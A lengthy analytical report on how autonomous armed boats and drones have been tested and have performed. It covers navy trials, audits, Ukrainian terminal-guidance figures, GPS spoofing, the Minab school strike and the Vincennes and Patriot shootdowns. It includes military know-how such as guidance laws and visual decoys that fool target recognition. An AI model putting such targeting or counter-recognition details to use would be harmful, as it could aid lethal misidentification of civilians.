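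The first point is fair, because a trial that never finds a fault is probably too easy. The second is weak without details of the other tests, since a thousand successful bench runs of one engine would not test whether 30 boats can work together. Anduril also endorsed the view that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late. That's a sensible way to develop a boat that someone can tow home, but it would be a poor standard for deciding which ships to sink.

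### The trials that went well

Sea Hunter, an experimental medium USV, took part in RIMPAC 2026, a large multinational exercise in the Pacific. Its builder, Leidos, claims that it operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles, according to Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026). Even if Sea Hunter needed no human help over that distance, the zero-failure bound from earlier would rule out only intervention rates higher than about one every 670 nautical miles. Those would be interventions in steering or machinery, because no public account describes the ship identifying targets.

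Defense Daily also reports that a second Leidos vessel, presumably Sea Hunter's sister ship Seahawk, became the first medium USV to deploy in a carrier strike group. It may be the vessel that the navy announced in October with the *Theodore Roosevelt* group but did not name. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) also reported in October that a medium USV was on its first deployment. Working beside crewed warships for weeks is a harder test than a solo voyage, but the navy has not published how often sailors had to take over.

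The shipbuilder HII tested a smaller boat, the Watcher, in a DIU programme for the Marine Corps. It delivered two in December 2025. According to Naval Today's *HII’s Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026), DIU judged the Watcher suited to missions that include crossing hundreds of miles of "contested waters", loitering while watching for threats, and sprinting to intercept an uncooperative vessel. These are the boat's intended missions, and listing them doesn't mean the tests took place in contested waters.

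The Watcher programme also included assessments in "degraded environments", but neither HII nor DIU has explained the term publicly. It could mean jamming, rough seas or a weak radio signal. HII claims that the boat's control system supports AI recognition of contacts, but gives no accuracy figure.

Seven companies took medium USVs to sea in 2026 to compete for production contracts. The US Navy had asked for ships that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in waves of up to about eight feet, carrying up to 25 metric tons (The Maritime Executive, *Prototype Warfare*, 2026). On 29 September it announced that it would buy ten vessels each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel (Ceder, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*, 2026).

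The four losing companies, including Leidos, also completed their sea tests, so completion didn't distinguish the winners. The navy has not released scores that might. A 2,500-mile voyage at 25 knots takes 100 hours, so a ship could meet that requirement without proving that it can operate for weeks. Josh Richards argues in the Maritime Executive article that endurance demonstrates a ship's engineering, but that the navy would begin to learn other things, including how commanders can use these ships when communications degrade, by operating them repeatedly alongside destroyers and Marines.

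In 2025 a small navy USV called Lightfish crossed the Atlantic from South Carolina in just over two months. Engineers at Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic monitored it around the clock. The crossing is good evidence of endurance under constant monitoring, but a boat with jammed communications would have to operate without that monitoring.

The Marine Corps tested five prototypes of its Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel in 2023. *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, states that the vessel showed it could direct itself to a patrol area, manoeuvre safely around another vessel and fire munitions at simulated maritime targets. Its weapon is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it attacks. The system launches it against "designated" targets, a word that implies someone had already chosen them.

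| Trial | Human help | Jamming | Weapon use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Hunter at RIMPAC, 2026 | No public details | None reported | None reported |
| Seahawk with a carrier group, 2026 | No public details | None reported | None reported |
| Watcher, 2025–26 | No public details | "Degraded environments", undefined | None reported |
| Medium USV competition, 2026 | No public details | None reported | None reported |
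| Lightfish crossing, 2025 | Engineers monitored it day and night | None reported | None reported |
| Marine Corps vessel, 2023 | A pilot could direct the vessel | None reported | Munitions fired at simulated targets |

### What official testers and auditors found

DOT&E describes the Marine Corps test as an early assessment that was never meant to determine whether the vessel was effective, suitable or able to survive. Testers collected no data on whether the vessel could withstand a cyberattack, which matters because it takes orders by radio. DOT&E put its fuller findings in a classified report in May 2024. By then the Marine Corps had ended the rapid prototyping programme, and it now plans to restart development in fiscal 2027 with more emphasis on reconnaissance.

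The test office also found reliability problems in the navy's uncrewed minesweeping boat and linked them to the boat's design. A navy official later said the service had dealt with them, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report*. Testers who didn't build the boat found its faults while engineers could still fix them, which is the purpose of independent testing.

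Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, have looked mainly at management. They interviewed 200 defence officials and found three problems, described in The Maritime Executive's *GAO*: leaders and priorities changed too often, uncrewed vessels competed with crewed ships for money, and the navy set detailed requirements before the technology existed. The navy agreed, and in late 2025 it moved about 200 projects from 25 offices into one organisation.

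According to Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*, GAO also reported that the navy planned to merge its large and medium USV programmes, and that delays to the Orca, a large uncrewed submarine, might keep it from becoming a regular programme. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), which covers navy vessels generally, called for better testing tools and more involvement by the people who will use the ships in combat.

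These audits help explain why the 2025 trials went badly. The navy was combining boats, radios and software from many suppliers while the offices responsible for them kept changing. None of the audits measured how often a boat misidentifies a ship.

### Engines with nobody to listen to them

Sailors on a crewed warship check its machinery day and night and notice an odd noise, water in the fuel or a filter starting to clog. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, argue that replacing those sailors with computers creates a loop, because the computers need power and cooling from the same machinery they monitor.

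Weed might block the ship's seawater cooling intake, causing the network equipment cabinet to overheat and shut down. The ship would then lose both its monitoring and its communications. A sailor on board could have prevented this by cleaning the filter. A circuit card that comes loose in rough seas could cause the same loss.

The Mayflower, an uncrewed research ship that IBM helped to build, did not finish its first attempt to cross the Atlantic because a metal coupling on its generator failed. It completed the 3,500-mile journey in 2022 despite a problem with its electrical power. Panter and Falcone credit constant monitoring and contact with a team ashore for catching both failures before they became catastrophic. A ship whose communications were jammed would have no such contact. Even when the link works, an enemy can use the radio reports a ship sends about its engines to find it.

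In December 2025, Congress responded by requiring a mechanical test in contracts for medium and large unmanned surface vessels. The propulsion and electrical systems must run for 720 continuous hours (30 days) without any maintenance before the navy can accept delivery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The builder may run the test on land, where the systems aren't exposed to waves or seaweed.

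One successful run is weaker evidence than it seems. If failures arrive at a steady rate and average one every M hours, the chance of completing the test is

e^(−720/M)

A system that breaks down every 720 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of passing a 720-hour test, and one that breaks down every 240 hours, or ten days, has a 5 percent chance. So a single run without a failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system averages at least ten days between failures. This calculation is crude because it assumes a constant failure rate, while real engines wear out, but repeated runs would be more convincing. In 2021 the Office of Naval Research sought a power system that could go more than 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months, without scheduled maintenance.

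Breakdowns also affect decisions about force. Panter and Falcone expect uncrewed ships that carry sensors to fail sooner than the crewed ships that carry missiles. Commanders would have reason to fire, perhaps at poor targets, while they still had usable information about the enemy. A designer could create the same pressure in a single armed boat by programming it to count an unfired missile as a loss. As the boat's cameras and computers failed, its software would become more likely to fire and have worse information about the target.

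### Trials outside the US Navy

British accounts are mostly about buying boats and practising with them. When Anduril announced a partnership with the British boat maker Kraken, it claimed that Kraken's boats had proved their speed and endurance in Britain's Project Beehive, but gave no results on target recognition (ASDNews, 2026). In a Baltic exercise in June 2025, the British patrol vessel HMS *Pursuer* used a GARC to practise countering uncrewed boats, which tested the defenders more than the GARC.

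Australia, Britain and the United States tested underwater detection together in 2026. A seabed sensor detected an uncrewed submarine and passed the track to an operator, who could decide how to respond, according to the company release in Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026). The three countries had come closer to testing autonomy under electronic attack in TORVICE, a 2023 trial in Australia that exposed robotic vehicles to jamming and interference with satellite navigation, but that trial took place on land.

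In Turkey, the armed USV ULAQ hit a target with a laser-guided missile during a 2021 exercise while an operator controlled the boat remotely. In 2018, the Chinese company Yunzhou demonstrated coordination among 56 small boats moving in formation. Neither demonstration showed that a boat could choose its own targets. China publishes so little about its military trials that its navy could have gone much further without outsiders knowing.

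### Choosing targets under jamming

None of these public accounts describes an armed boat at sea choosing its own targets while someone jams its communications. The trials have tested parts of this scenario separately. The Marine Corps vessel fired munitions, but at designated targets and with no reported jamming. In the 2025 demonstration for the Joint Staff, three boats found and tracked simulated threats without attacking. The boats in the August outage lost their link and stopped. A classified trial may have combined all of this, in which case the navy has evidence that outsiders can't judge.

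A navy could test an autonomous boat's decisions to attack without firing anything. It could replace the missile with a recorder that logs each time the boat would have fired, then cut the communications link without warning, jam satellite navigation and send a mixture of warships, ferries and decoys past the boat. Afterwards, testers would compare the log with the true identity of each vessel. They would also need to count the times the boat held fire when it should have attacked, because otherwise a boat that never fires would get a perfect score.

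Strong jamming near a busy port would also disrupt civilian ships and aircraft, but a remote test range has few civilian vessels for the boat to misidentify. The navy would have to hire fishing boats and ferries to provide that traffic at a remote range. At 20 encounters a day, one boat would need about 150 days to reach the 2,995 clean trials required for a standard of 1 in 1,000. Two dozen boats could log that many encounters in about a week, but testers would have to apply the earlier correction for shared software and scenarios.

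## The combat record in Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukrainian forces fly drones through deliberate jamming every day, and no public sea trial has clearly included such jamming. Most of the evidence comes from small aircraft over land. These aircraft fly for minutes, while an armed boat may be away for days, but both can lose contact with their operators before finishing an attack.

### Holding a target after the link drops

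The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using video from its nose camera. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. She writes that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. A truck at 64 kilometres an hour moves about 190 metres in that time, so a jammed drone that flies straight on will probably miss it.

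Terminal guidance is meant to solve this problem. A person chooses the target, and software then steers the drone onto it whether or not the link survives. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the signal fades, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction so that it flies through the jamming. Once the pilot has found a target and confirmed it by eye, a lock-on function takes over the final approach. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim towards a weak spot.

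The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this that costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. A common steering rule for this kind of chase is much older than neural networks:

turning rate = N × rate at which the target's bearing changes

The drone turns N times as fast as the bearing drifts, where N is usually between 3 and 5. If the bearing drifts by 1 degree a second and N is 3, the drone turns by 3 degrees a second until the drift stops. A constant bearing and a shrinking distance mean a collision, and ships' officers watch for the same two signs to avoid one.

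The software only has to track the object the pilot marked, not identify it as a truck, so under the Pentagon's definitions the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the pilot instead sends the drone to search a forest road and attack any truck it finds, the software selects the target and the drone is autonomous.

Little time also passes between the approval and the strike. Bondar puts the average range at which the software recognises targets in combat at 1 kilometre, and the best at 2. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 1 kilometre in 36 seconds, and if all goes well the target stays in view throughout. A boat making 30 knots would need a little over two minutes to cover 2 kilometres. Ukraine's experience therefore supports letting a jammed boat finish an attack on a ship still in view, but it offers much less support for letting the boat search for that ship again an hour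 later.

### Who counted the hits

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. She bases these figures on agreement among interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, and some of these interviewees also make the product. She does not state how many sorties the figures cover, over what period, or what counts as a sortie.

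She also writes that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, which fits these numbers. The average number of attempts per hit is 1/p, where p is the chance of a hit, so a 12 percent chance means about eight attempts and a 75 percent chance means between one and two. But both claims come from the same study, so one only weakly confirms the other.

The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told Bondar that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Guidance that hits 75 percent of the time is five times as successful as a pilot who hits 15 percent of the time, but less than twice as successful as one who hits 40 percent.

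The denominator could matter just as much. Suppose pilots launch 100 guided drones and lose 40 to jamming, weather and flat batteries before anyone sees a target. The other 60 lock on, and 45 of them hit. The hit rate is 75 percent per lock-on but 45 percent per launch. If the figure for manual drones counts every launch and the figure for guided drones counts only lock-ons, the comparison makes the software look better than it is. Bondar's study does not establish which denominator her interviewees meant.

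Few drones had AI guidance at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Units may have given the scarce modules to their best crews or saved them for the most suitable targets. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, and calculated a twelve-fold increase in killing power. On Bondar's figures, a fleet in which half the drones hit 75 percent of the time and the rest 15 percent would average 45 percent, three times the hit rate of the same number of drones without AI guidance.

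Newer figures are inconclusive. Swift Beat's Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance, reportedly scores direct hits more than 70 percent of the time and had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. It isn't clear how many of those missions were attacks or who judged the hits.

Ukraine's General Staff gave better-defined figures in October 2026. It said Ukraine had shot down nearly 60 percent of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones over three months, and 80 percent during some attacks, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. These figures combine the work of fighter aircraft, guns, missiles and interceptor drones, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

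| Published figure | Who supplied it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% hits without guidance, 70–80% with it | People interviewed for CSIS | Number of sorties, dates, what counts as an attempt |
| 30–50% for highly skilled manual pilots | Front-line operators interviewed for CSIS | Number of missions and difficulty of targets |
| Over 70% direct hits for Bumblebee | Unclear | Number of attacks |
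| Nearly 60% of Geran-4 drones shot down | Ukraine's General Staff, in UA.News | Separate results for each weapon |

Terminal guidance very probably helps a great deal. The mechanism is simple, it removes a known weakness, and an army that sees the results every day has decided to buy much more of it. The size of the improvement is far less certain.

A hit may also fail to destroy the target. Bondar explains that current systems aim for a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably strike the tank but may miss the spot where a hit would destroy it. A small explosive boat could likewise strike a large ship in the wrong place and fail to destroy it.

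### Software that looks for its own targets

Bondar concluded in 2025 that no system on the battlefield could yet pursue goals with little supervision in complex conditions, mainly because the AI was not good enough. People still decided whether to attack. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but operators controlled the machines remotely. The Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by comparing the ground below with stored maps, but a person still handles most of the final approach.

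A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard made a similar distinction in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. He said that existing systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance.

Accounts from 2026 suggest that operators are leaving more of the targeting to drones. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where it searches for and identifies the target itself. That drone would be autonomous if the operator had named only a type of vehicle. The article also includes a claim that AI helps to select and recognise targets in practically every published video of long-range strikes on Russian supply routes. Viewers can't verify this from the footage, because a drone diving at a truck looks the same whether a pilot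 or a program chose the truck.

In the same article, the expert warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could turn the drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. This concern applies directly to boats. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman adds that the software matches camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand a situation as an operator does.

Bondar describes one system, the ZIR module, that can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Both armies use civilian vehicles, so correctly identifying a minivan does not establish whether its passengers are combatants. The same is true of a trawler and its crew.

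### Western drones under Russian jamming

Skydio, an American company, sent its X2 drone to Ukraine with a radio that used fixed frequencies. It had built the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for places like Iraq and Afghanistan where drones met little or no jamming. Russian jammers cut the drone's communications and shortened its range, which damaged its reputation with Ukrainian troops. The X2 met its specification, but it failed under distribution shift because the specification had left out jamming.

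Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a replacement, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The company has shipped about 1,000 of its drones to Ukraine. The X10D mostly does reconnaissance, so its record is much better evidence of how well drones can stay in the air and find equipment than of how well they can decide what to attack.

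The Wall Street Journal investigation that described Anduril's stalled boats also reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024, after they crashed and missed targets. Jamming is only one possible cause of such failures.

Some Western systems have done better. In 2024 the V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft made by another American company, Shield AI, passed a flight test at a Ukrainian range while seven powerful jammers operated at once. In a second demonstration, Ukrainian forces flew a V-BAT 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a Russian air-defence battery and sent back coordinates for a successful rocket strike. This account comes from the company's discussions with CSIS, and Shield AI engineers were there to help. It shows that an aircraft can work through heavy jamming, but people, not the V-BAT, fired on the battery.

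Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, told Bondar that Ukraine's own jammers frequently disrupt its drones. A warship defending itself with jammers could likewise lose contact with its escort of uncrewed boats just as an attack began.

### Tyres, wooden launchers and painted ships

Armies in this war also use visual deception against software and pilots. Russian ground crews have laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that this can stop image-recognition software from identifying an aircraft. British defence intelligence reported that year that Russia had painted silhouettes of ships on quays, probably to confuse drone operators.

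People also fall for decoys. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired at least ten naval cruise missiles at them. The missiles presumably flew where their crews had sent them. A link to a human operator therefore does not guarantee protection against decoys, although a person with time can sometimes ask for a picture from another angle.

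Bondar says AI can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, provided engineers keep retraining it on recent images. But Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). He gave no count to support this estimate, but it deserves some weight because he has no obvious commercial reason to understate the technology's abilities.

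He also gave no false-positive rate. Reducing missed targets tends to increase false alarms. Software that accepts a half-hidden shape as a truck will find more trucks, but it will also mistake more other things for trucks. The laboratory results on decoys and adversarial patterns point to the same weakness.

The need for constant retraining is a particular problem for a navy. Ukrainian companies get new pictures of Russian equipment every day, but a navy at peace has few close-up pictures of enemy warships trying to deceive it. It would have to collect them after the war began, when its boats might already be at sea and out of contact.

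### Ukraine's sea drones

Ukraine's naval drones resemble low speedboats without seats and cost close to $250,000 each. They have done more than any other weapon to convince admirals that uncrewed boats matter. Reuters, in a report carried by TRT World, describes them as "primarily remote-controlled" and credits their one-way attacks with effectively neutralising Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

Ukraine's drone boats had their best-documented successes in early 2024, when they sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Caesar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. Ukraine published video of the attacks, and British defence intelligence accepted that the ships were lost. Ukraine's military intelligence also says that its boats shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and a Su-30 fighter in May 2025, using heat-seeking missiles. After launch, such missiles home in on a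 hot engine by themselves, using a form of guidance that predates modern AI by decades.

These results show that small uncrewed boats can sink warships and suggest that they can threaten aircraft. The results are poor evidence that software can identify a target, because pilots ashore watched the video and steered the boats. Identification was also fairly easy, since Ukraine had almost no large warships of its own in those waters that a pilot could mistake for the enemy's.

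Pilots control the boats largely through satellite internet, especially Starlink. In 2022, according to Elon Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, a group of Ukrainian explosive boats lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet off Crimea and washed ashore without exploding. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off, but later corrected this to say that coverage had never been available there and Musk had refused a request to enable it. The boats lost their connection without any enemy jamming. Drifting ashore spared bystanders but left the boats where Russian forces could collect them.

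Ukrainian forces have continued to depend on Starlink. When it failed for about two and a half hours in July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the outage had affected the whole front. *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (Euronews, October 2026) reported a similar vulnerability in air defence. The US Navy's drifting test boats also used Starlink.

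Software on board could reduce this dependence, but in 2025 Bondar still listed AI navigation for sea craft among the major challenges ahead. Terminal guidance is difficult from a small boat because a camera one metre above the water has a view of the surface only to about 3.6 kilometres, and waves can hide even a nearby ship for a second or two at a time. The tracker then has to find the same ship again, which is a mild problem after so short a gap but quickly gets worse as the gap lengthens.

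In October 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, presented a new version of its Sea Baby boat and said it included AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting. This claim comes from the boat's owner and needs an independent check. Conventional friend-or-foe systems send a coded radio signal and wait for a coded reply. A correct reply identifies a friend, but a ship that doesn't reply isn't necessarily an enemy, because merchant ships can't reply and a friendly ship's equipment may have failed. If the SBU's software judges by appearance instead, testers could check it fairly easily by showing it Russian, Ukrainian, neutral and civilian vessels in varying weather and counting the mistakes of each kind.

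### Ships in the wrong place

Satellite interference provides rare public evidence because it affects merchant ships, whose positions anyone with a receiver can follow. In June 2017, about 20 ships near the Russian Black Sea port of Novorossiysk received satellite positions that placed them at an inland airport. Any captain could see the error. An uncrewed boat can catch such an error by checking whether its reported position is on land, but this check fails if a spoofer gives it a false position at sea.

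False tracks can also make a ship appear hostile when it isn't. In June 2021 AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Software that relied on AIS would have reported two NATO warships making what looked like a provocative approach, even if its classifier had made no error.

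Finland and Estonia have complained for years about interference in the Baltic that they trace to Russia. Finland's coastguard said in 2024 that it had led ships off course. Crews can usually recover by using radar and looking out of the window, which is why the interference causes few accidents. This is a concern for uncrewed boats, because the good safety record depends partly on having sailors aboard.

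Two accidents in 2025 show how hard it is to prove that interference with satellite navigation was the cause. In May the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Ship-tracking companies linked the grounding to interference because the ship's reported positions had jumped about beforehand. In June the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz during a period of heavy interference, and *Front Eagle*'s broadcasts had recently placed it on land in Iran. But the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry said preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

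Those explanations may be compatible, since bad position data can lead an officer to misjudge. The evidence that bad data caused the grounding is stronger, because a ship that follows a false position can easily hit a reef. Two ships in sight of each other have radar, lights and radio, and should be able to avoid a collision without GPS. Tracking data alone can't settle either case, because it records the output of the navigation receiver, not what the officers on the bridge believed.

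### Uncrewed vessels in the Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 brought uncrewed vessels into the crowded waters that naval planners worry about. In September, Iran released a video that it said showed a burning American Saildrone, a surveillance USV, near the Strait of Hormuz. *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) quotes an American official as replying that every Saildrone was accounted for and working.

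There is no such dispute about an American underwater drone captured on 8 September. It was a Dive-LD, which Anduril builds for surveillance and other long missions. A spokesman for US Central Command called it a defective older model that carried no sensitive data and no classified sonar or radar. One analyst thought the capture could nevertheless help Iran's Revolutionary Guard improve its own designs.

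Whatever the fault was, the capture shows that an enemy can get hold of an uncrewed craft and study any software it carries. Bondar reports that Ukrainian companies already encrypt the AI software on their drones to make it harder to study.

On 29 November American forces destroyed an Iranian USV that was trying to lay mines in the strait, according to JNS's *US destroys Iranian mine-laying drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Central Command said that its forces had watched the Revolutionary Guard launch the boat and that an aircraft hit it with a guided weapon before it laid any mines. JNS does not report whether a person or the boat's own software was steering.

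The Americans had seen where the boat came from, which a camera that first detected it in mid-strait could not have established. Central Command also says that more than 4,000 commercial vessels have passed through the strait under American protection in recent months. A classifier with a 1 percent false-positive rate, checking each vessel once, would have wrongly labelled about 40 of them as targets.

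### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that American forces had not adequately verified the target or updated their intelligence on it, and had acted recklessly.

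The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the school strike in Iran. Its investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Without the inquiry's text, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed or what the AI did.

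Other reporting puts more of the blame on people. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for the sake of speed. Both this and Bloomberg's account could be true, since staff can rely too much on a system's target list while dismissing its warnings.

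The strike did not involve a weapon acting alone after losing its link, so it can't be used to measure how well such weapons identify targets. But if officials under pressure can click past a warning that information is out of date, that is another reason for the approval timer on a jammed boat to block the shot instead of only logging a warning.

### Attacks that nobody films

Most of what the public knows about drone attacks comes from videos that armies chose to release. Suppose pilots make 1,000 attacks and hit with 150. If their army publishes 90 percent of the hits and 5 percent of the misses, viewers will see 135 hits and about 43 misses. The success rate will appear to be 76 percent when it is really 15 percent. These publication rates are invented, but any army has reasons to publish more of its hits than its misses.

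Jamming makes this worse because it also cuts the video. When a pilot loses the picture 300 metres from a tank, the drone may hit the tank, a wreck beside it or an empty field. Unless a second drone is watching, nobody on the attacking side will know which it hit. Attacks after a lost link therefore have the poorest records. An onboard recorder would solve this for drones that return, but most attack drones destroy themselves in a successful attack.

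Hit rates also don't measure whether the target was the right one. If pilots choose the wrong target in 2 percent of attacks and the hit rate is 15 percent, 1,000 attacks produce three wrongful hits. Terminal guidance that raises the hit rate to 75 percent would produce 15, because the software steers the drone to the chosen target even when the choice was wrong. Still, only 2 percent of hits would be wrongful, as before, so an army that needed only a fifth as many attacks to destroy the same number of targets would cause no more wrongful hits. An army that kept launching as many drones would cause five times as many wrongful hits, even as its published hit rate improved.

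Counting wrongful hits requires investigators who can reach the site, identify the dead and learn what the attackers knew. The attack in Minab hit a school that had its own website, and there were more than 150 victims. It drew a UN mission, several newsrooms and demands from Congress, yet the Pentagon still has not published its findings. A fishing boat that sinks at night with four people aboard leaves much less to investigate, and if the weapon that sank it had lost its link, the navy operating the weapon might not know it had fired.

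## The accident record of automated naval and air-defence weapons

Warships and air-defence batteries have used highly automated weapons since the 1980s. Official inquiries into their accidents are often better evidence than hit rates from Ukraine, because investigators could compare the machines' recorded data with what the operators believed. Most of these older weapons follow rules that engineers wrote, whereas a modern armed boat might rely on a classifier trained on data.

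### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the system that links the ship's radar, computers and missiles.

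The tapes show the airliner climbing inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The error seems to have begun when an operator using the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment briefly saw a military code and announced an F-14. He had left the equipment set to the range of the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis itself never linked that code to the airliner.

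The airliner's track number, which identified it on the crew's consoles, also changed during the flight. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up the old number and got a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the tapes recorded about 380. Some of the crew may have been reading data for the wrong aircraft, but the investigators didn't establish this. A navy medical team suggested that stress had led a crew member already certain of an attack to reject data that didn't fit.

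The captain of the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, and two sailors on his ship recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. They said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who didn't remember hearing it. On *Vincennes*, an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. The *Vincennes* captain had less than four minutes between learning of the contact and deciding to fire.

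The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Their finding is good evidence that a machine can be trusted to track an aircraft, but Aegis could not identify the aircraft's type. The crew had labelled the flight "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, under an instruction that the published report leaves out. Software that followed the same instruction would have started with the same label.

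After the inquiry, the US defense secretary promised to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Two shootdowns over Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that can classify targets and, in its automatic mode, engage them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first, on 22 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died.

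The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's software misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the descending jet met them. The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

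Poor communications made the mistake more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and they hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. An armed boat that lost its communications link would lack similar information and would also have no crew.

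On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one of the two allied aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. It also found that the main coded IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

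Patriot performed well in its main role, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and succeeding against at least eight. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put its friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two wrongful engagements out of 11. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties, so the same two accidents also amount to one per 20,500 sorties.

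Both figures are correct. If each sortie counts as one chance to make a mistake, a false-positive rate of about 0.005 percent was enough to make almost a fifth of the engagements wrong, because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. (With only 11 engagements, the 18 percent is very uncertain, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent.)

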